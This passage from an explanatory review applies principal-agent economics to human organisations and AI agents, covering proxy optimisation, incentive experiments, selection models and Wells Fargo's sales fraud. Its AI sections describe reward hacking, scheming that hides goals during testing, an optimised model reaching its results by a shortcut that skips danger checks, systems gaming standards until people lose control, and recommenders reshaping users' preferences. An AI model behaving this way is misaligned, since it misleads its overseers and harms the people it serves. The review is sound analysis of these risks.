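Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between measured and true results for profit and the environment, and m and f are the costs to the manager and the firm of departing from the division each prefers. Suppose the firm wants an even division, both costs are 1, and the correlations are 0.9 and 0.1. The ideal manager would put only 30% into profit if left alone. The firm pays her 0.35 per unit of measured profit and 0.15 per unit of measured environmental performance. It would pay a manager who shared its preferences 0.32 and 0.18, so the misaligned manager's pay is more one-sided.

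On average, the effects of pay and bias cancel out, and the misaligned manager puts exactly half the resources into each goal. The aligned manager would put 63% into profit. The benefit of misalignment is modest, however, since incentive pay adds 0.165 to the joint gain of firm and manager if she has the ideal bias, compared with 0.152 if she is aligned.

The claims office could similarly hire an employee who gives speed a weight of 1 and care a weight of 3. The bonus that distorted the first employee's work adds 2 to the weight on speed, so this employee weights speed and care equally and divides her day evenly between them.

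Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model explains how a firm can sincerely commit to environmental and social goals while paying its executives mainly for financial results, a practice critics have called window dressing. The firm uses pay for the goal it can measure, and pursues the poorly measured goal through the people it hires and the culture it builds. They apply the same reasoning to universities that pay for publications while cultivating a teaching culture, and to hospitals, which need doctors who put patients first if they pay for short-term results.

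A hypocritical firm would also combine broad statements with narrow pay, so the combination doesn't show whether a firm is sincere. Under the model, the firm's choice of managers could help show this. A sincere firm with a poor environmental measure should choose managers who care about the environment more than its owners do, and should want less of this bias as the measure improves. Chaigneau and Sahuguet offer these as testable predictions but do not test them.

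Deliberate misalignment is useful only under certain conditions. An aligned manager is better if she knows nothing that the board doesn't, if the measures are either perfect or worthless, or if one measure directly reveals how she divided the resources. Misalignment also works only while the manager keeps the preferences she had when the firm hired her.

### Optimising an incomplete proxy

The employee in the multitask example still gives care some weight, but a program whose objective leaves care out gives it none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out when such an omission is disastrous.

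The model describes the world as a list of attributes that a person values. More of any attribute is better for the person but uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot, which here means any AI agent, receives a proxy for the person's utility that covers only some of the attributes. It keeps raising the proxy as far as the resources allow.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Software that divided the 8-hour day and scored only speed would spend all 8 hours on speed, for a value of 11.3. The loss can grow no further because hours spent on care cannot fall below zero.

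The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no such limit. First, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach that level lie within a bounded region, so pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any proxy that leaves something out, by any method, eventually takes the person's utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the first condition fails, unlimited loss is no longer guaranteed.

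The reasoning depends on how trade-offs change as they continue. Suppose the robot moves resources from care to speed one unit at a time. The first move adds 1 to utility through speed and subtracts 1 through care. Each further unit of speed adds half as much as the one before, while each further unit of care lost reduces utility by twice as much. After ten moves, the gains total just under 2 and the losses total 1,023. If every move gained 1 and lost 1, the robot could continue forever without a net loss, but states of equal utility would then extend without limit, so the first condition would fail.

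Optimising a proxy may raise utility at first and then lower it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content site, utility is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16, and the site's algorithm maximises a proxy, revenue plus engagement. If the algorithm raises those two evenly and lowers the others evenly, utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four reach 5. But the algorithm continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the others are 0, which lowers utility to about 14.1, so someone who saw only the earlier rise would wrongly conclude that the proxy was a good one.

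The person can avoid the decline by revising the proxy. In the extended model, she checks the state of the world at regular intervals and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. These checks are not enough if the robot may raise the proxy in any way, because it could destroy most of the site's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The safest choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

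The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from an attribute relative to the resources it uses. On the site, those are revenue and engagement at the start. Near the current state, any increase in a proxy built from these attributes also raises true utility. Once the state leaves this safe region, the person chooses again. Each proxy is still incomplete, but she replaces it before it does harm.

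This procedure can stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy can cover only two attributes, and three of the four are at 1 while the fourth is at 9.85. Utility is equally sensitive to the three scarce attributes, so the robot might raise two of them at the expense of the third, and improvement is no longer guaranteed even though utility is only 12.9. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant, the person can have it trade the most plentiful attribute for a scarce one, and repeated trades lead to the best state. But the robot can hardly hold an attribute constant if nobody has listed it.

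Revising the proxy also requires the person to see the whole state, including the attributes the proxy omits. The claims office left out care because it could not measure care routinely. It could still review a sample of decisions each month, as long as the software did not change too much between reviews or interfere with them.

### Whether the theory fits AI agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that the economic theory applies to any system of AI agents with hidden information and conflicting goals. Information is hidden because each sub-agent reads different documents and returns only an answer. The supervising program would have to read everything the sub-agents read to know everything they know, and delegation would then save little.

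The paper applies this to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its principal does not share. If a system already in use secretly works against its principal, economists would call the problem moral hazard, or hidden action. If it conceals its goals during testing so that its developers will release it, the problem is adverse selection, or hidden type. The distinction is useful because monitoring addresses hidden action and screening addresses hidden type. The paper notes that it is unclear what a contract with an AI system would be, and suggests treating public release as the moment of hiring. Its evidence of conflicting goals comes largely from simulations in which models faced replacement, so it does not show that sub-agents in ordinary use have such goals.

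The problem of hidden information also applies to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, a legal analysis, Kolt (2025) expects it to be worse than with people, because AI agents may act too quickly and in too many places for anyone to follow. The problem of different objectives applies too, but not always for the same reason. Kolt notes that the usual worry about human agents is motivation, whereas AI agents often fail through lack of competence. For example, a better incentive would not correct a customer service agent that gives wrong information because it is unfamiliar with a policy.

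Risk aversion is harder to apply to a program, which has no household budget that a bad month could upset. If its risk aversion r is 0, the formula for the best share gives b = 1, so there is no reason to accept partial alignment in return for a steadier income. Alignment is still difficult because of what the measure of output omits, which is the subject of the multitask and proxy models.

A program also lacks the option to quit. The hidden-effort contract includes a fixed sum because the employee could work elsewhere, but a program doesn't choose between employers. Fines and dismissal may not deter it either. Kolt quotes two other legal scholars, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money". Designers could give a program resources of its own to protect, but that would create the conflict of interest that the contract is supposed to solve. The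 company that supplies the program can lose money and can quit, so the standard theory fits the office's contract with that company better than it fits the program.

The closest thing the program itself has to pay is the reward used in training. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces this comparison to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who described the reward as an incomplete contract in 2019. The comparison is limited because pay influences what an employee does with preferences she already has, whereas training helps form whatever preferences the program has.

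Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI agents. They replace the working day with a fixed budget of computation, and assume that the agent's weight on each quality is a weighted average of the evaluator's reward for it and its true value to the principal. Suppose the two count equally, speed and care each have a true value of 1, and the evaluator gives a reward of 2 for speed and nothing for care. The agent then weights speed at 1.5 and care at 0.5, the same three-to-one ratio as the employee with the bonus. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent always puts less than the ideal effort into qualities that nobody evaluates. The proof doesn't assume that the agent is risk-averse, dislikes work or can quit, so this part of the theory transfers best to AI agents.

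Some of their other claims are too strong. They propose predicting distortion with an index that divides the agent's weight on a quality by its true value, and say that the agent overinvests in any quality that scores above 1. The agent can actually underinvest in such a quality, because all the qualities compete for one budget. If three equally valuable qualities have weights of 5, 1.1 and 0.5, and the gains follow square roots as before, the second gets less than 5% of the budget when it should get a third.

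Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools. Ten tools that all interact create 55 things to check, one for each tool and one for each pair, and twenty create 210. If an evaluator doubles the number of checks from 10 to 20 as the number of tools doubles, coverage still falls from 18% to under 10%. This count treats all faults as equally important and ignores that a single check on whether a claim was settled correctly can catch many of them.

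Researchers can directly test how AI models respond to incentives. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had models choose between answering their own question for a reward of 0.35 and paying a fee to discover a danger facing another agent. If a model found the danger, the team succeeded and earned a total of 1, of which the model received a stated share. Helping therefore earned the model more only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee, although the team as a whole gained at every share tested.

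When scripts played the other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was five percentage points below the break-even point, and always helped when it was five points above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping left it worse off, although it had correctly identified which choice paid more. When models played every part, Fable 5 helped in 55.6% of cases with no fee and only 5.6% with a fee of 0.15. A self-interested agent is a good model of some systems in some settings, but the same system may behave differently in another setting. Payoffs in the scripted test were certain, so it could not measure risk aversion.

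Another of Malenfant's experiments shows what can go wrong when rewards depend on results. An optimiser rewrote the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to improve its score in the game. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which the model paid to check for danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the dangerous option always had the highest listed value, so the model could avoid it without checking. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to 0%. Good results in the hidden-effort contract are at least evidence of effort, whereas the model got its good training results here by using a shortcut.

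Researchers also disagree about whether the theory can be used to estimate how much harm misaligned AI could do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which automated systems game every standard that people apply to them, until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this does not fit what economists know about agency failures. Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the objection in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* and concluded that the economic findings do not transfer easily to AI. The models seldom include agents more intelligent than their principals, their results are sensitive to small changes in assumptions, and agency rents are too narrow a measure of the possible loss. The gold-mine example has this last limitation. The miner can only work or shirk, and the most he can collect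 is his $100 bonus, because the model does not include the option of taking the gold.

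## Models in which goals or relationships change over time

People's preferences change over a career, and institutions change their targets, staff and purposes. Any of these changes can misalign parties who once agreed.

### Why early drift is easy to miss

Suppose the employee at the claims office starts with a weight of 3 each on speed and care. She still divides an 8-hour day between them, and the institution still values them equally. Over the years her weight on care falls, while her weight on speed stays at 3.

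| Weight on care | Hours on speed | Hours on care | Value from speed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

The institution loses 0.3 from the first fall in her weight on care, 1.4 from the next and 3.0 from the last. When she divides her day evenly, an extra minute is worth the same on either task, so the institution loses almost nothing when she moves the first minutes from care to speed. For example, it loses about 0.02 if her weight on care slips from 3 to 2.7. Later moves cause larger losses because she has little time left for care.

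The office would struggle to notice the early stages. A fall from 16 to 15.7 is only 2%, which normal month-to-month variation could hide. Meanwhile, the value from speed, the only part the office measures, rises by 18%, so her manager would probably think she was improving.

Early drift does little harm only if the parties start out well matched. If her weight on care had been 2 when she joined, a fall of one would have caused a loss of 1.4. The final split of 7.2 hours to 0.8 is the same as the one a bonus for closed cases produced in the static example. The office could restore the even split there by withdrawing the bonus, but here it would have to change what she cares about.

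### How a purpose loses its hold

The sociologist Robert Merton described one cause of such drift in 1940. A bureaucracy needs its officials to be predictable, so it trains and promotes them for following rules. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and follow them even when this defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. For example, a claims assessor might insist on original receipts from a family that lost them when its house washed away. She receives no bonus for doing this, so her employer can't correct it by withdrawing one.

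Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek (2024), in *How institutions decay*, offer a broader explanation based on goal-framing theory, a theory of motivation from social psychology. The theory has four assumptions:

- People act within one of three mindsets: hedonic (feeling good now), gain (improving their money or status) or normative (doing the right thing).
- Only one mindset is in the foreground at a time, and it determines what a person notices.
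- Cues in the surroundings, especially other people's behaviour, keep a mindset in place or replace it.
- The hedonic mindset is the strongest and the normative one the weakest.

Commitment to an organisation's purpose tends to fade unless something keeps renewing it. Herzog and colleagues call an organisation's rules and norms strong when people have more motivation to follow them than they need. Suppose an employee would check a claim against a surveyor's report even if it took an hour, but it takes only ten minutes. She could lose most of her motivation before she skipped a check. An office that records only whether staff follow the rule would not notice the decline until the surplus motivation was gone.

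Once somebody skips a check, others may follow. Colleagues treat each other's behaviour as evidence of what is normal, often without discussing it, and the norm can shift further each time. A threshold model that Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how two offices with nearly identical staff can end up behaving very differently. Suppose one of ten employees skips checks whatever the others do, another joins in once she sees one colleague skipping them, another once she sees two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up skipping checks. If the employee who needed to see one colleague had needed to see two, only the first person would have skipped them.

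Incentives can also draw attention away from the purpose. Herzog and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, where ever-higher performance standards and pay that favoured self-interest led employees to book earnings before the company had made them. They also cite a study that asked Dutch auditors about hypothetical clients. Auditors at firms that tied promotion to revenue were more likely to accept clients in breach of professional standards than auditors at firms that promoted by seniority.

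These cases fit the theory but do not establish its most distinctive claim, that decay can occur while an organisation's formal structures stay the same. Enron's managers chose its pay scheme, and the audit firms chose their promotion rules. To test this claim, researchers would have to follow organisations whose rules and pay did not change.

### Hiring and departure

An office's priorities can also drift even if no individual employee's do. Suppose half the staff of a large claims office are careful and half are fast. Each year 20% of the careful employees leave, perhaps because the pressure for speed frustrates them, but only 10% of the fast ones do. If the office replaces everyone who leaves from an applicant pool that is half careful and half fast, the careful share of staff falls from 50% to 41% after five years and eventually settles at a third.

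The result is worse if managers hire people like the present staff. Each loss of a careful employee then makes the next careful hire less likely. The careful share falls to 38% after five years and keeps falling towards zero. In the first case, half of every intake is careful however fast the office has become, and this limits the drift.

Even the people most committed to an organisation's purpose sometimes leave. Herzog and colleagues describe volunteers who left a centre for victims of sexual assault and domestic violence although they still believed in its work. The volunteers had expected the work to make them feel good about themselves, but the centre expected them to manage pain and self-doubt alone. Newcomers can also weaken a group. In a model by the economic historian Avner Greif, they have an incentive to exploit a system built on trust because they did not help build it and have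 no reputation to lose.

### Targets and purposes that move

The ratchet effect occurs when employees hold back because good results would raise their future targets. Suppose the office pays the employee half of her output above a target, and sets each quarter's target at her previous quarter's output. An extra unit earns her 0.5 now but raises the next target by one unit, which costs her 0.5 next quarter. If she values next quarter's pay at 90% of today's, the unit is worth only 0.05 to her. With the cost of effort used in the hidden-effort model, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

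The office can reduce the problem by giving past output less weight in the target. If it sets the target halfway between last quarter's output and a fixed standard, her effort is 0.275. If the target never depended on her output, her effort would return to 0.5.

An employee who is holding back can look, from outside, like one who has lost commitment. One way to tell the difference is to watch her effort when she is about to leave. In her last quarter, she can't be punished with a later target, so she would raise her effort to 0.5 if she had been holding back, but would have no new reason to try if she had stopped caring about the work.

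The institution's purpose can also change while its staff do not. Suppose that after a flood the insurer decides care matters three times as much as speed, so its value becomes 2 × √(hours on speed) + 6 × √(hours on care). An employee who still divides her day evenly produces 16, as before, but the best division, 0.8 hours on speed and 7.2 on care, would now produce 17.9. Her work is no worse than it was, so the office can detect the agency loss only by comparing her work with the new purpose.

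Staff may see a change in a company's goals as a betrayal. Herzog and colleagues describe a marketing company whose chief executive had promised equality and a sense of family. He then decided to expand the company, and in three years it grew from 12 employees and 300 projects a year to over 30 employees and 770 projects a year. The staff took this as greed. After further incidents, they stopped asking him for explanations and assumed he was being hypocritical. Herzog and colleagues present the case as a decline in the employees' commitment, but it was the chief executive who moved away from the company's original values.

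### Promises that depend on a future together

Some of what an institution wants cannot be written into an enforceable contract. The head of the claims office can recognise careful work when she reads the files, but she could not prove in court that it was careful. She can still promise a bonus for it. Economists call such an arrangement a relational contract, an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship.

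Suppose the promised bonus is B. If the head breaks the promise, the office saves B but the employee stops taking extra care. The office then loses a gain of g, net of bonuses, in every later period. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of gain next period. The total loss is g × (d + d² + d³ + …), which equals g × d/(1 − d). The promise is therefore credible only if

B ≤ g × d/(1 − d)

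With a bonus of 10 and a gain of 2 per period, d/(1 − d) must be at least 5, so d must be at least 0.83.

The discount factor, d, reflects both patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. Suppose the office values a guaranteed gain next period at 0.95 times the same gain now, and the employee has a 90% chance of staying each period. Then d is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the office can credibly promise a bonus of up to 11.8. If her chance of staying falls to 80%, the expected relationship shortens from ten periods to five. Now d is 0.76 and the limit is 6.3, so she has no reason to believe a promised bonus of 10. She may stop taking extra care before anybody has broken a promise. New software that reduced the office's gain to 1 would also cut the limit, from 11.8 to 5.9.

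This kind of failure is more sudden than the drift in the employee's weight on care. The promise of 10 stays credible while d falls from 0.90 to 0.84, but fails just below 0.83. The office could offer a smaller bonus, but the employee would probably take less care in return. If both sides know exactly when the relationship will end, no bonus is credible. The office has no reason to pay in the last period, so the employee takes no extra care then. With no future cooperation to lose, the office has no reason to pay in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

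In a long relationship, the trust that makes a promise credible can also stop people from checking. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2021 report on 38 Dutch public and semi-public organisations whose leadership had deteriorated. In almost all of them, internal controls were missing, weak or sidelined, and such failures were more likely the longer the top director had served. One director, in office for 19 years, had his housing corporation pay for his Maserati. The report covered only organisations that had gone wrong, so it cannot show how often long service does harm.

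### Different planning horizons in a simulated firm

Parties who want good results may still disagree about when they want them. Blanco-Fernández (2026), in *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics*, simulated a firm whose chief executive looks further ahead than its department heads. Each of the firm's three departments makes four yes-or-no decisions. How much a decision adds to performance depends on some of the other decisions, which in some versions of the simulation include decisions made in other departments.

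In each of 100 periods, every department head proposes the two policies for their department that would earn them the most immediately. The chief executive combines the proposals at random into two candidate policies for the whole firm, estimates what each would earn her over her planning horizon, and adopts the better one if it beats the current policy. Her pay depends on the firm's performance, with later periods weighted much more heavily. Blanco-Fernández tested horizons of 1, 10 and 100 periods, running each version of the model 1,500 times.

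Firms did best when the chief executive looked only one period ahead, as the department heads did. When the heads kept their posts throughout, firms whose chief executives looked furthest ahead finished 7.1 to 10.1 percentage points behind, and were 11.4 to 16.4 points behind on average over the whole run. They improved slowly for most of the run, then closed part of the gap in the last ten periods, when little of the run was left and their chief executives chose much as those who looked one period ahead did.

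The misaligned firms nearly caught up in only one setting, where departments did not affect each other and the firm chose new heads every period. There the final gap was 0.8 points but the average gap was 4.2, so comparing only the final results would miss most of the loss.

Blanco-Fernández attributes the loss to the chief executive turning down immediate improvements in favour of plans that depended on proposals the department heads never made. The simulation therefore combines a difference in goals with a lack of information, because she might have chosen differently had she known what the heads would propose. It also gives patience little chance to help, because a policy has its full effect in the period the firm adopts it, and nothing resembles research that costs money now and earns it later. The results are a good reason to check that plans match what staff will do, but weak evidence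 that chief executives should be short-sighted.

### Selection among machines

The office drifted because its careful employees left faster than the others. Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI systems that spread at different rates.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a market economy in which machines make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software contains a number h, the amount of output it turns into new machines before it makes anything for people. The new machines carry copies of the same software. In the efficient economy h is 1, so each machine replaces itself once and devotes the rest of its output to consumers. People decide how much electricity a machine gets, but they cannot change its software. Ely and Szentes ask whether a few machines would spread if a copying error gave them a different h.

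They prove three results:

- If buyers can read the software perfectly, an efficient economy can be stable. The market can give machines with h above 1 a price of zero. Their owners then earn nothing from the extra copies and supply less electricity, so the error does not spread.
- If buyers cannot tell machines apart, any machine with h above 1 gets the usual electricity and multiplies faster. In the only stable economy, machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.
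- If buyers see an imperfect measure of how many machines each machine makes, the only stable economy is again the one without consumption, however accurate the measure is.

A numerical example helps explain the last result. Suppose the measurement error is never larger than 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine with h of 1.05 has a 12.5% chance of giving a reading that no normal machine could give. If the market destroys its copies when that happens, its line dies out. A machine with h of 1.01 has an advantage of only 1%, but it gives an impossible reading just 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% per generation despite the monitoring.

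The result describes where the economy can settle, but getting there may take a very long time. At 0.5% per generation, the line needs about 140 generations to double. If the measure were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing line would need about 14,000 generations to double. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses another selection model to argue that the mix of AI types does not change at once when human control ends. The alignment people see soon afterwards can therefore mislead them, because it may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains.

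Ely and Szentes's proof also requires that errors become vanishingly rare near the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with h of 1.01 would give an impossible reading 5% of the time, which outweighs its 1% advantage, and the proof would fail. People in the model also cannot repair software or choose which designs to copy. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich make a related objection to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that selection guided by people with foresight need not favour selfishness.

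### Selection among agents that can refuse to trade

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes that people cannot control AI agents after the start and examines whether the agents could keep each other aligned. The agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, and a hops farm and a barley farm must trade to make beer. Each agent sends part of its beer to people and invests the rest in taking over new farms, which inherit its principles. Giving more beer to people therefore slows an agent's growth. But agents can see each other's principles before trading, so they can refuse to trade with selfish ones.

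Chassang proves that rules such as "share with humans" and "trade only with agents that share" cannot keep a population aligned, however many layers they have. Suppose the top rule is to trade only with agents that refuse selfish partners. No other rule punishes an agent for dropping it, and dropping it can bring more trade. Once enough agents have dropped it, the rule below becomes the top one, and agents can drop that for the same reason. A rule that refers to itself prevents this. If agents refuse any partner that lacks their full set of rules, including this one, a rare deviant finds almost nobody to trade with and dies out.

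That protection works against rare deviants in a very large population. In a finite population where mutations keep occurring, several deviants may appear close together. If enforcers send half their beer to humans and trade only with each other, selfish agents are left to trade among themselves. Selfish agents then grow faster than enforcers once they exceed a third of the population, so enforcers must exceed two-thirds to take it over again. Chassang proves that as mutations become very rare, a population of ten consists entirely of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time. This share falls towards zero as the population grows.

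Chassang's alternative is a pragmatic enforcer, which shares with humans and refuses selfish partners when its own type is in a large majority, and behaves selfishly otherwise. It therefore never grows more slowly than a selfish agent. He proves that, with only these two types and very rare mutations, the population spends at least half its time with all agents pragmatic and sharing with humans. He assumes that mutations in each direction are equally likely, which he considers optimistic because there are more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

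He also tested the idea with 100 farms run by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, a set of written principles. One principle was to return at least half the beer to humans, though the pragmatic version of the constitution made this conditional. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms changed hands and the agents revised their principles based on their results. He ran each constitution ten times.

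| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share only | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, refuse selfish partners | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Share, with a self-referring rule | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Alignment declined in all four groups. In the last 20 rounds, farms in the three groups without pragmatic enforcement sent only about 6% of their beer to humans. Compared with simple enforcement, the self-referring rule raised the share of beer sent to humans but hardly changed the amount, because agents turned down so many productive trades.

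The principles rarely vanished all at once. They became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best, which resembles Merton's goal displacement. Some of this comes from the design, because an agent could keep only ten principles and had no other memory, so its duties to humans competed for space with its working notes. Chassang also chose high rates of turnover and mutation to save money. The runs are therefore better evidence of how the rules compare with each other than of how fast real systems would drift.

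Visible principles were not enough in Chassang's model, although transparency could protect the efficient economy in Ely and Szentes's. The main difference is that human-owned firms in Ely and Szentes's model can stop supplying electricity to a machine that is bad for consumers, whereas the humans in Chassang's model can only receive beer.

### AI systems that change what people want

In the selection models, human interests stay fixed while the machines change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead consider an AI system that changes the preferences of the person it serves.

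They extend a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, the system's action can change both the outside world and the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which scores the system's actions. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The designer must then decide whether to rely on the person's judgement at the beginning, at each moment or at the end.

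In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Suppose the system tries to maximise Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment. Showing him the first theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over three steps the total is 100, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

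Using Bob's initial preferences throughout avoids this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. In their other example, a therapy chatbot encourages a patient's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them when its designers learned his preferences, even if he would later have questioned them.

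The same choice arises at the claims office if software recommends how the employee should spend her time and learns from her ratings. If her weight on care falls from 3 to 1 while she uses it, recommendations that suit her new preferences will get excellent ratings, even though the institution's value has fallen from 16 to 14.3. Software that kept using her original preferences would still recommend an even split, but it would also ignore her new preferences when she had good reason to change.

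Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing. Making the system plan over a shorter period can remove some incentives to influence people but create others. Mathematics alone cannot always determine which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers can fit a harmful change in one story and a welcome one in another. Their examples show that these incentives can exist, but not how strongly deployed systems respond to them.

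## Field evidence from human workplaces

Studies of real workplaces give good evidence that employees respond to whatever determines their pay, even when this harms their employer. There is less evidence that pay or a workplace changes what people want, and some of it conflicts.

### Employees who respond to the measure

Some companies pay salespeople an accelerating commission, whose rate rises with their sales for the quarter. Suppose a salesperson earns 2% on her first $1 million of sales each quarter and 10% on anything above that. Two customers are each willing to pay $1 million. She earns $40,000 if they sign in different quarters and $120,000 if they sign in the same one. She therefore has good reason to offer the second customer a 10% discount for signing early. The discount costs the company $100,000 and still leaves her with $110,000.

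Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading seller of business software agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would raise their commission. The mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. This didn't require anyone to falsify a sale, because the commission scheme made the timing of a deal matter much more to salespeople than to the company.

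The multitask model predicts that a bonus for quantity will reduce quality if the employer can't measure quality. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested this prediction in Chinese factories by introducing a bonus for quantity. Managers observed only how much each worker produced, so the researchers hired inspectors to check quality in secret. Their data covered 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations.

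The effect depended on how the factory already paid its workers. Among those on a flat wage, the bonus greatly increased quantity and sharply reduced quality. Workers on piece rates produced only slightly more, and the researchers found no significant loss of quality.

Piece rates may still harm quality. In the claims office, the bonus for closed cases cut the employee's hours on care from 4 to 0.8. A second bonus of the same size would cut them only to 0.3, because so few hours were left. Similarly, before the experiment began, workers on piece rates may already have given up most of the quality they were willing to sacrifice. The experiment measured only the effect of adding a new bonus, so it leaves out any earlier effect of their piece rates.

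Supervisors also respond to the measures used to judge them. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms who had their own quotas. A manager who is close to her quota has a personal reason to keep a weak salesperson and lower that person's quota, even if the firm would prefer a replacement. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13–15% of the cases in which managers kept poor performers or adjusted their quotas. A firm that relies on managers to correct its employees' incentives must therefore consider the managers' incentives too.

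Paying employees a bonus in advance, and reclaiming it if they miss the target, can reduce sales. Behavioural economists had suggested that employees would work harder under this arrangement to avoid the loss. Pierce, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, describes a test at 294 car dealerships, which were randomly assigned to receive the same sales bonuses either before or after the sales period. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5% and cost $45 million in revenue over four months. Pierce attributes losses of this kind to stronger incentives for gaming, meaning behaviour that secures the bonus without serving its purpose.

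### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

At the American bank Wells Fargo, such behaviour grew over many years. The bank's retail division, the Community Bank, pursued cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Wells Fargo told investors that it sold customers what they needed, and regularly published the average number of products per household as evidence of success. That number was a proxy for how well the bank served its customers.

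Two official accounts describe what happened at Wells Fargo. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of its independent directors, whose lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (February 2020) contains facts that the bank formally admitted. Those admissions are important because the directors were investigating a bank they helped to oversee. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called their investigation only nominally independent.

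From 1998, Wells Fargo put more emphasis on sales volume and annual growth. Managers in the Community Bank called some of its sales targets "50/50 plans", because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The bank ranked its regions, branches and employees against their targets, in some cases daily. A January sales campaign set higher daily targets, and some employees held back accounts in December to count them in January. In Los Angeles, managers had to run between two lines of costumed colleagues to a whiteboard and report how many sales they had made.

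Wells Fargo's quarterly cash bonuses for sales were small. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could receive $250 for the quarter, while one who averaged 13 could receive $800. The difference was a little over $2 for each additional sale. Bankers could earn other bonuses, and promotion often depended on sales, but the bank's directors concluded that pressure to meet targets was a stronger cause of misconduct than bonuses. Many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they fell short.

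Fear of dismissal is also an incentive. An employee who opens an unwanted account to keep her job may still care about customers as much as she ever did, so evidence of pressure doesn't show that her goals changed.

Employees opened accounts without customers' permission, forged signatures and persuaded people to accept products they didn't need. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. In its 2020 agreement with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that it had opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and other products between 2002 and 2016.

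The targets also grew from a base that included these accounts. Suppose a branch sells 100 accounts in a year, but customers want only 90 of them. If demand stays the same and the target rises by 5% a year, the branch must sell 15 unwanted accounts the next year and about 20 the year after. Over those two years, the number of unwanted accounts doubles even though the target rises by only about a tenth. Regional managers warned of this problem, but senior executives rarely allowed for it when they set new targets.

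### How a second measure became another target

The Community Bank did try to measure quality. It tracked the funding rate, which is the share of new checking and savings accounts where customers deposited more than a trivial sum. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The bank later based the pay of bankers and their managers partly on this rate.

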